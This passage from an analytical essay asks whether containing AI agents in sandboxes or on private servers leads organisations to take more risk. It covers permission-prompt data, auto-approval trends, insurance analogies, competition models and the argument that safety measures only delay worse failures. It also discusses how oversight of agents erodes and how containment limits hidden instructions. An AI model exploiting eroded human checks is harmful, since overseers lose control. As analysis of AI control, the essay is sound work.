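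Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly, so the cases can't show how often confidence in a safeguard leads to harm. They do suggest that it is sensible to ask what each safeguard was built to stop and to keep checking everything else. An organisation can also set limits before it contains the model, such as which records the model may read and which actions need a person's approval, and then relax them when its own tests show that the error rate is low enough. Such limits work like the ceiling on capability in Trammell's model, at which safety work can no longer lead the actor to take on more risk.

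### Evidence from agents' users and insured firms

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides some direct evidence on whether containment leads people to give agents more freedom. It normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that its staff saw 84 per cent fewer of these prompts when they ran the agent in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and which servers it can reach. The agent did more without asking because the sandbox made more of its actions harmless.

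Anthropic intended this, and it may have made the work safer overall. In 2026 the company reported that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those actions are surely fine, but people who approve prompts all day may also stop reading them. If a developer goes from 100 prompts a day to 16 and spends the same total time on them, each one gets about six times as much attention. But the developer could also stop paying attention altogether, and the 84 per cent figure doesn't show which happens.

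Users also give agents more freedom over time without any new safeguard. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all of its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with hundreds of sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a sensible response to experience or a sign of complacency. The study doesn't compare people who use a sandbox with people who don't, so it provides little evidence about containment.

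Insurance, like containment, protects people from the consequences of their own risks. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory. They found that insurance led to more traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers had less to lose from a crash.

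Firms that buy cyber insurance haven't clearly become more careless. In 2023 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found no compelling evidence that insured companies are much more likely to pay ransoms to hackers, which critics had long suspected because the insurer covers the cost. Insurers also have a strong interest in preventing carelessness. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many refused to cover companies that lacked basic precautions such as a second step at login.

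A hospital that runs AI on its own server has no insurer setting conditions on how it does so, particularly as many insurers now exclude AI from ordinary policies. The people who set up the server may also decide how much to rely on it. Judging containment by the example of cyber insurance may therefore understate its risk, because a firewall comes without the conditions that insurers attach to their cover.

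None of this tests whether organisations take more risk after choosing a model they control, and the hospitals described earlier don't settle the question. Saint-Luc gives patients' records to a contained model, but Duke gives them to a hosted one, so containment wasn't necessary for using sensitive data. Bonn carefully tested whether its server could leak and then offered the service to thousands of employees, although some radiologists in its trial had reported critical errors. Bonn may have expanded the service because it felt protected, or because the service was useful and staff check what it writes. Only a record of how the hospital made the decision could show which.

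A proper test would be fairly easy to run. A large organisation could give similar departments the same model, hosted in-house for half of them and by a vendor for the rest, and tell each department which it had. Researchers would then compare the files staff upload, the permissions they grant and the share of answers they check. If staff with the in-house model checked fewer answers, this would be harmful risk compensation, because where a model runs doesn't affect whether its answers are right. Until someone does this, the claim that containment makes organisations careless rests on theory and on analogies with drivers.

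### Competition between firms

Competitors can push a firm to take more risk than it would choose alone. For example, two law firms might each be able to let agents file court documents without a lawyer's review. If only one does so, it cuts its prices and takes $50,000 of profit a year from the other. If both do, neither gains any business. Mistakes by an unsupervised agent cost the firm that uses it $60,000 a year at first, so neither firm takes the risk.

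Then both firms contain their agents, and the cost of mistakes falls to $30,000. A firm now gains $20,000 if it alone stops supervising its agents. Its rival then loses $50,000 if it keeps supervising and $30,000 if it stops, so it stops too. Both firms end up $30,000 a year worse off than before they contained their agents. Their clients may be better off if the firms pass on the savings, but clients also bear some of the cost of the mistakes.

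Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager (2023) studied the same problem among AI developers, using a model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, more expensive computing power makes similar developers safer only if spending raises performance faster than it raises safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, with a fixed pool of resources divided among the firms. When more firms compete, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed rather than safety. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good.

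Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This reasoning applies only weakly to organisations that use AI. A hospital isn't harmed much when another hospital's model leaves out an allergy, so it has a good reason to stay out of a race it expects to lose money on. It could still feel pressure to keep up if patients or staff prefer the faster hospital.

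Lowering the risk can also start a race between firms that had held back out of fear. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms don't race when the risk is high, but they can race for ever when it is low. A safeguard that moves them from high risk to low could therefore speed them both up, and the total danger might rise or fall. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to agree on a slower pace, since neither can tell whether the other is keeping to it.

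These are theoretical results, and the companies' behaviour fits them only loosely. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed a deal within hours. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) treats this as a sign that one company's restraint achieves little on its own. But OpenAI slowed Astra in August while its rivals were still working. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer one reason this could make sense. If a firm can convince others that it is committed to going slowly, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Law firms could make a similar commitment through a professional body that requires a lawyer to review every filing, whether or not the agent is contained.

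### Whether safety measures only delay a worse failure

A more radical argument holds that safety measures are dangerous even if nobody responds to them by taking more risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now than to let her die later. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

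- An AI system will fail at some point, in a way that kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result should be.
- Safety measures make the first failure come later, when AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

If the argument holds, people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask which step to reject. They don't extend the argument to all precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

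An organisation might keep giving a contained agent more authority for as long as nothing goes wrong. If containment prevents small accidents for five years, the first accident could happen when the agent runs the whole payroll. An earlier accident, when the agent could only draft emails, would have done less damage and might have taught the organisation to be careful.

The argument's weak point is that it counts only the first failure. Suppose a system's power, and the harm from any failure, grows by one unit a year. If it has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year, the first failure comes after two years on average and does two units of harm. With a safeguard that cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the first failure comes after ten years on average and does ten units of harm. By this measure, the safeguard makes things five times worse. Over 20 years, however, it cuts the total expected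 harm from 105 units to 21.

The argument still holds if the first failure ends everything, because no later harm can follow, or if an early failure would make people stop using the AI. Neither condition is typical of an organisation's own use of AI. A hospital that finds a mistake in an AI-written summary will correct it and keep using the AI, and it will probably find many more mistakes.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and must get ever closer to perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. They add that if people use AI to improve safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may stay roughly equal, but even a brief period in which the power to harm is greater could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that any safeguard will hold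 for ever, but they are less persuasive for a model whose power isn't growing, such as a copy of Qwen on a hospital's server that can only summarise files.

Others accept that failure will come but consider its wider effects. For instance, people may learn from it, or AI may do enough good in the meantime to outweigh the damage. A hospital could make the latter case by comparing the hours its doctors save with the harm from the errors it finds.

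The remaining reply is that containment is mostly mitigation, which means it reduces the damage from a failure instead of helping an organisation do riskier things. A firewall like Bonn's limits what a hidden instruction can achieve, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow one. Containment can still lead to more risk if the organisation treats each month without an incident as a reason to give the agent more power while leaving the containment unchanged. An organisation that extends an agent's permissions therefore has to test again whether its containment would limit the damage from a failure.
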